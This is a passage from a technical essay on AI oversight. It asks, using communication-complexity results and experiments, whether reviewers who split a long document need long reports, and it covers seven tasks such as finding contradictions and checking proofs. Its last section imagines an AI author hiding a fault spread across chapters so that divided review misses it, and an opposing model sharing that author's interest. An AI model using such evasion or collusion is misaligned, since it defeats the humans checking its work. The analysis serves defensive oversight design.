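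The bounds also show that defenders can fix a scheme containing a hard subproblem by giving the whole subproblem to one worker, provided that worker is trustworthy, can read all the relevant material, and can solve it. The scheme is in serious trouble when the material is too large for any trusted worker to read and the subproblem also meets the other conditions.

How much one such subproblem matters depends on whether an adversary chose its contents. If faults arise by accident, most will fall in the other 999 subproblems, and the officer can refuse to approve anything that depends on this one. An adversarial author who knows which subproblem the workers can't check has a reason to put the fault there.

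## Which oversight tasks plausibly inherit it?

Two of seven common oversight tasks seem likely to need long reports in practice. They are finding a rare conflict between two long texts and reviewing work whose author may have spread a fault over several parts. Four others usually have a short protocol. The evidence is inconclusive for the seventh, judging whether a long book, plan or research programme is coherent. These verdicts come from checking each task against the five conditions: how the input is split, whether the evidence is complementary, whether the answer must be exact, where the inputs come from, and whether anyone can point to the fault.

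### Contradictions between two long texts

Suppose a chemical company has a safety manual and a set of purchasing rules. Alice reviews the manual, Bob reviews the rules, and the licensing officer wants to know whether the two conflict. Any protocol that can determine this for every pair of texts also solves disjointness, the problem in which Alice and Bob hold sets X and Y from a list of n substances and must decide whether the sets overlap.

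1. For each substance in X, Alice writes a sentence that allows the plant to store it.
2. For each substance in Y, Bob writes a sentence that forbids the plant to store it.
3. Alice and Bob run the protocol on their two texts.
4. If it finds a contradiction, some substance is in both sets. If it finds none, the sets are disjoint.

Writing the texts takes no communication, so the protocol itself must use on the order of n bits, even if it is randomized.

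That can still be far less than the length of the texts. In Razborov's hard cases, each set contains a quarter of the list. With 10,000 substances, each text then has 2,500 sentences, or about a million bits at 50 characters a sentence. But Alice can send one bit per substance, for a total of 10,000 bits, which is slightly less than half a page of ordinary text. The length of the report has to grow with the number of rules, however wordy they are.

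Real rules don't come from a short agreed list, but this adds little to the communication needed. Suppose each text has 1,000 rules. Alice and Bob use public randomness to give every possible subject a 30-bit code, and Alice sends the codes for her rules, which takes 30,000 bits. There are a million pairs of rules across the two texts, so the chance that two different subjects share a code is about 0.1 per cent. *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012) proves that a single message about k items needs on the order of k · log k bits when there are enough possible items, so no other code can do much better. If Alice and Bob can converse, Håstad and Wigderson's protocol for small sets, from *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007), needs only on the order of k bits. Without public randomness, it needs about log log n more bits, where n is the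 number of possible subjects. For a billion subjects, that is five bits.

The amount of communication needed also depends on what counts as a conflict. Suppose two construction crews each have a schedule listing the crane they will use in each of k hours. If the schedules should be identical, any difference is a conflict, and a 20-bit fingerprint of one schedule will almost certainly reveal it. If the crews must never use the same crane at once, a conflict is any hour for which both schedules list the same crane. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) proves that finding out whether such an hour exists takes on the order of k bits, no matter how many rounds of messages the crews exchange.

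Codes work only if Alice and Bob give the same subject the same name, which is difficult in ordinary prose. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts in collections of workplace policies. One collection, from a local government body, has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. The system adds a sentence of context to each clause, converts the result into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, and keeps about 31,000 pairs whose numbers are similar. One language model screens these pairs, and another reads each remaining pair together with the five clauses on either side.

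This method reduces the number of comparisons but not the amount of communication. At 32 bits per number, the numbers for one clause take about 25,000 bits, while the text of a 150-character clause takes 1,200. If Alice and Bob were in separate offices, Alice would send fewer bits by sending the text of her clauses.

The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the collection. With GPT-5.1 as the final reader, the system found 76 of them and raised five false alarms. In 16 of the 24 misses, GPT-5.1 received both clauses but rejected the pair, usually because it classified them as covering different situations. Longer reports would not have prevented those 16 errors.

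Genuine conflicts were much rarer. In 43 sets of university regulations and 27 volumes of US Defense Department personnel rules, Sami and colleagues found five contradictions that nobody had planted, four of them between separate documents. For example, one volume ranks people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses, while another requires managers to choose a military spouse who is among the best candidates. The personnel rules contain about three million pairs of clauses but only two known conflicts. There may be more, since the system misses some.

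Conflicts are more common on Wikipedia. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used a language-model system to search the rest of it for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The estimated rate is 3.3 per cent (± 1.7 points), which is also a minimum.

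If 3.3 per cent of Alice's facts contradicted something in Bob's text, she could send 100 at random and have more than a 95 per cent chance of including a contradiction. If only two of her 1,000 rules contradicted his text, she would have to send about 78 per cent of them to have a 95 per cent chance. Sampling therefore helps when contradictions are common, as in a sprawling encyclopedia, but not when editors have already removed most of them.

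The reduction proves that finding contradictions is hard in the worst case, and carefully edited texts probably come close to that case. Confidence in the claim about edited texts is only moderate, because the officer can often sort both texts by subject before she divides them. She can also ask a model that has read everything to name the conflicting clauses. Sami and colleagues had two models read each document in full and list its internal contradictions. The models found over 90 per cent of the planted ones but raised seven or eight false alarms for each. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm by reading two clauses, which takes time but little communication.

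### Faults that involve several software components

Alice's and Bob's teams each write part of a warehouse program. Alice's part locks the stock records, so that nothing else can change them, and then locks the orders. Bob's part locks the orders first and then the stock records. Each part works by itself, but if both run at once, each can hold one lock and wait forever for the other, which is called a deadlock.

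Disjointness also reduces to finding deadlocks. Suppose there are n separate pairs of locks. For each pair in X, Alice's program takes the first lock and then the second. For each pair in Y, Bob's takes the second and then the first. The programs can deadlock exactly when X and Y share a pair, so reviewers who each read one program may need to exchange on the order of n bits.

Programmers can easily avoid this by making every program take its locks in alphabetical order. No deadlock of this kind can then occur, and each reviewer can report in one bit whether a program follows the rule.

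The teams can also run the parts together. None of the failures that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied needed more than six conditions. If each condition is a setting that is either on or off, a random test meets a given set of six with probability 1/64. About 293 tests then trigger the fault with 99 per cent probability, however many other settings the program has. But if a fault needs two independent events that each occur in one test in 1,000, triggering it with the same probability takes about 4.6 million tests.

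Once a test fails, finding the components responsible is usually quick. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use an older search method called QuickXplain to find conflicting claims, and it suits components too:

1. Divide the components into two halves and test each half alone.
2. If one half fails, repeat the search inside it.
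3. If neither fails, the fault needs components from both. Keep one half in place and remove components from the other until only the necessary ones remain.
4. Keep those necessary components in place and reduce the first half in the same way.

Finding k responsible components among N this way takes on the order of k · log N tests, or about 20 for two components among 1,000, ignoring constants. The method assumes that adding components never hides the fault.

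Interaction faults are therefore unlikely to need long reports when somebody can run the whole system. Confidence in this conclusion is fairly high, but it rests on records of past failures and an analogy with conflicting claims. The conclusion doesn't cover systems that nobody can test as a whole, such as a plant that hasn't been built yet.

### Harm that shows only in a total

A million clicks on an advertisement from the same customer may be fraud, even though each click is harmless on its own. The closest formal problem is counting. If 1,000 workers each read up to a million sessions and report the number of suspicious clicks, each report takes 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits.

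Anthropic's hierarchical summarization, which the company described in 2025, uses longer and less exact reports. The summary of each interaction records what the user wanted, any effects outside the conversation, and details such as the language. A second summary usually covers all of one user's interactions. It describes the kinds of use and possible harms, and cites example interactions so that staff can check them.

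These summaries can reveal harms that nobody planned to count. Sumers and colleagues gave the model a list of harms but also told it to flag anything else that was plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't specifically cover.

Apart from misuse by known testers, the worst they had seen was a small amount of advertising spam. This is only weak evidence that there was nothing worse, because the review procedure could not reveal a pattern that the summaries left out. Staff started from a user's overall summary and read the cited interactions and a random sample only if the summary suggested a violation.

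Grouping interactions by user can also hide harm. If a click farm uses 500 accounts that each click a few times a day, every account may look harmless. Software can instead send all records about one advertisement to the same worker, and each record needs only an account number and an advertisement number, perhaps 60 bits in total. But someone must first think of grouping by advertisement. If the harm depends on a rare coincidence between two accounts and not on a total, the task becomes disjointness again.

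Confidence is high that known totals need only short reports, because adding up the counts is a short protocol. Confidence is moderate for patterns nobody has thought of, because the evidence is one company's experience.

### Long proofs and calculations

Suppose a model submits a 500-page calculation of how far an explosion at the plant could reach, and fifty workers check ten pages each. If every step follows from earlier results, the calculation is right, so each worker can either report "no error" in one bit or name a faulty line. When page 300 relies on a result from page 12, the worker checking page 300 needs the statement of that result but not its derivation. The two workers can use a fingerprint to confirm that both pages state the result identically.

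When workers check the steps of a proof, one worker's mistake doesn't reverse what the others have found, as it would in parity. If workers wrongly reject one sound step in 1,000, a correct proof of 10,000 steps produces about ten false alarms, which the officer can send to other workers. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step without such mistakes.

An argument can fail even when every step is sound. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, collected 2,598 answers from three small language models to questions that require several facts. Human judges found every step sound in 2,059 answers, but 145 of those (7.0 per cent) still failed as a whole. In one case, a model was asked which of two films had the director who was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please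 Give*, but then answered *Please Give*. In other cases, the model pursued a different question or stopped too early.

Three standard tools that check claims against evidence caught at most 11.0 per cent of these failures when Chu and colleagues let them reject no more than 5 per cent of the sound answers. Two judge models that did not see the evidence did better with simpler comparisons. One compared the question with the reasoning and caught 66.7 per cent of the cases in which the model being checked had pursued the wrong question. The other compared the reasoning with the final answer and caught 56.5 per cent of the cases in which the model had reached the right answer but submitted a different one.

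These checks need only the question, the reasoning and the answer, so one extra worker could do them without long reports from the others. The officer's fifty workers could likewise all approve a correct calculation for the wrong chemical, so somebody has to compare the first and last pages with what she asked.

Step-by-step checking almost certainly doesn't need long reports when a worker can judge each step from a few earlier results. This follows directly from the protocol. The claim is less certain for informal arguments, where one step may depend on a large part of the work.

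### Chains of references

The interest rate in a loan contract may depend on a definition in a schedule, which refers to a master agreement, which refers to a notice that another department holds. Computer programs contain similar chains when one function calls another. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* formalizes following such a chain as k-hop reasoning, which takes a number of messages proportional to k in the worst case. The messages can be short. If naming a clause takes 20 bits and quoting it takes 1,200, following a chain of eight clauses takes less than 10,000 bits.

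This works only if the officer can ask follow-up questions. A model that has read all the documents can shorten the wait by listing the eight clauses in order, so that the people who hold them can check their links at the same time. If the list is wrong, at least one of them will find a link that doesn't match.

Branching can make the task much larger. If every clause refers to three others, eight steps can lead to 6,561 different clauses, and following all of them could require sending the entire contract. But an officer who wants one interest rate can usually follow a single branch.

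A reviewer can also make a mistake at each link. If a reviewer follows each link correctly 98 per cent of the time, a chain of eight comes out right about 85 per cent of the time. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let language models search a novel up to eight times before answering a question about it. Every model was less accurate on questions where it searched more often. Harder questions probably needed more searches, so this result doesn't measure the effect of extra steps alone.

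A single chain therefore needs only short messages if the judge can ask questions as she goes, but long messages if she can't. Confidence is high because both claims follow from theorems about the formal problem.

### Whether a long work hangs together

Suppose a funding body wants to know whether a research programme of five projects makes sense as a whole. Parts of this question are familiar problems: checking whether the budget covers all the projects is a count, and checking whether one project relies on a result that another expects to disprove is a search for contradictions. But there is no agreed formal definition of what makes the five projects together a good way to answer the programme's main question.

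Comparing the projects in pairs isn't enough to show that they can all go ahead. Suppose three projects each need a microscope throughout March and the laboratory has two. Any two projects can go ahead, but not all three. He et al. prove that there are sets of claims of any size in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is impossible.

They also describe a set of claims that behaves like parity. Each claim states whether a switch changes position at a certain step, and a final claim states that the switch ends where it started. The claims are consistent only if the number of changes is even, so altering any one claim reverses whether they are consistent. But workers who divide the claims among themselves need to report only one bit each, as with any parity. A work's consistency can therefore depend on every one of its claims and still be checked with short reports.

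He and colleagues gave models sets of about 30 claims and asked them to remove as few as possible to make the rest consistent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57 per cent of the valid claims when it judged the whole set at once, and 97 per cent when QuickXplain first located the conflicts. In another test, it did slightly better judging the whole set at once than with QuickXplain. Every planted conflict in the first test involved only two claims, so the improvement may not carry over to faults that span a whole work.

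Tests with novels come closer to that. In 2021, Wu and colleagues had to summarise books in pieces, but many models can now read an entire novel. Du and colleagues wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. They compared models that read the whole book with models that repeatedly searched it for relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models that can read up to a million tokens.

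| Model | Repeated search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.1 | 49.6 |

Without access to the book, no model scored above 11.7 per cent. These models date from 2025, and current ones probably score higher.

The searching model saw at most 24 passages of 512 tokens, about 5 per cent of an average English novel, so the 19-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't measure the effect of dividing up the whole book. Workers who together read all of it might have done much better. The questions also have definite answers about the story, and these are easier to check than whether the plot makes sense.

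Xu and colleagues had workers read every part of a text, and only one of their six tasks, naming a masked character, seemed to suffer mainly because the text was divided. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens brought little improvement on most tasks, which suggests that cutting passages in two was not the main problem and that any missing connections were between distant parts.

An overseer who relies on summaries also needs to know whether they are accurate. *LongNovel* (2026) finds that language models are still poor at detecting errors in summaries of novels. It tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do considerably better.

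A trusted model that can read a whole book doesn't need reports about it. A research programme with thousands of documents may be too large for one model to read, and the experiments don't show how much its reviewers would have to tell each other. The only evidence comes from analogies and measurements on simpler tasks, so confidence is low either way about whether the worst-case lower bounds apply.

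### Work whose author may have spread a fault

Suppose one AI model writes all thirty chapters of the dossier and gains something if the officer approves an unsafe plant. It could choose a fault that a reviewer can see only by combining several chapters. The nearest formal problem is secret sharing, where short reports can reveal almost nothing about the secret. But those theorems concern random numbers, whereas engineers can read a dossier and compare it with the physical plant.

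The officer can make the author's task harder by waiting until the dossier arrives before she decides how to split it. For example, she could give each of her thirty reviewers six random chapters instead of one, though each would then have six times as much to read. If the fault involves two chapters, there is about a 65 per cent chance that some reviewer receives both. If it involves four, the chance that some reviewer receives them all is only about 1.6 per cent. An author who expects this has a reason to spread the fault over more chapters.

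The policy experiment gives some idea of how hard even two-part faults are to find. When Sami and colleagues planted a contradiction between two documents, they rewrote the false clause in the vocabulary of the document where they hid it. In the local government collection, the final readers they tested found 82 to 94 per cent of the contradictions within a single document, but only 55 to 59 per cent of those between documents. The system had access to all the text, so workers with short reports would probably have found fewer. A determined author might also keep adjusting the clauses until the system missed them, but the researchers were building a benchmark and did not do this.

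The officer can still test the finished system or ask an opposing model to identify the fault. But the fault may appear only under rare conditions, and the opposing model may benefit from the same outcome as the author does.

Of the seven tasks, this one is the most likely to need long reports. If an author can build a fault that behaves like a shared secret, short reports will very likely miss it, because theorems cover that case. It is much less certain that an author could build such a fault into work that people can read and test, and only analogy supports that claim.

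### The seven verdicts

In the last column, "reduction" means a proof that connects the task to a formal problem, which may be hard or easy.

| Task | Formal problem | What lowers the cost | What remains | Are long reports necessary? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions between two texts | Disjointness | Sorting by subject; a reader who names the two clauses | Rare conflicts in different wording | Yes in the worst case; probably for long, carefully edited texts (moderate confidence) | Reduction; measurements of how rare conflicts are |
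| Faults between software components | Disjointness | Shared rules; running the parts together | Rare triggers; systems nobody can test whole | Usually not (fairly high confidence) | Reduction for the worst case; measurements and analogy for practice |
| Harm in a total | Count | Adding up reports; regrouping records | Patterns nobody thought to count | No for known totals (high confidence) | Reduction; measurements for open-ended monitoring |
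| Long proofs and calculations | Whether every step is sound | Checking steps separately; comparing the question with the answer | Steps that depend on much of the work | No (high confidence for formal proofs, lower for informal ones) | Reduction; measurements of failures that step checks miss |
| Chains of references | k-hop reasoning | Follow-up questions; a list of the links | Chains with many branches | Only if the judge can't ask questions (high confidence) | Reduction |
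| Whether a long work hangs together | No single one; partly counts and contradictions | A trusted model that reads everything | Works too long for one reader; judgements with no agreed rule | Unclear (low confidence) | Measurements on simpler tasks; analogy |
| Work with a deliberately spread fault | Secret sharing | Splitting at random after submission; tests; an opposing model | Faults over many parts that tests don't trigger | Probably, if an author can build such a fault (low confidence that one can) | Analogy with secret sharing |
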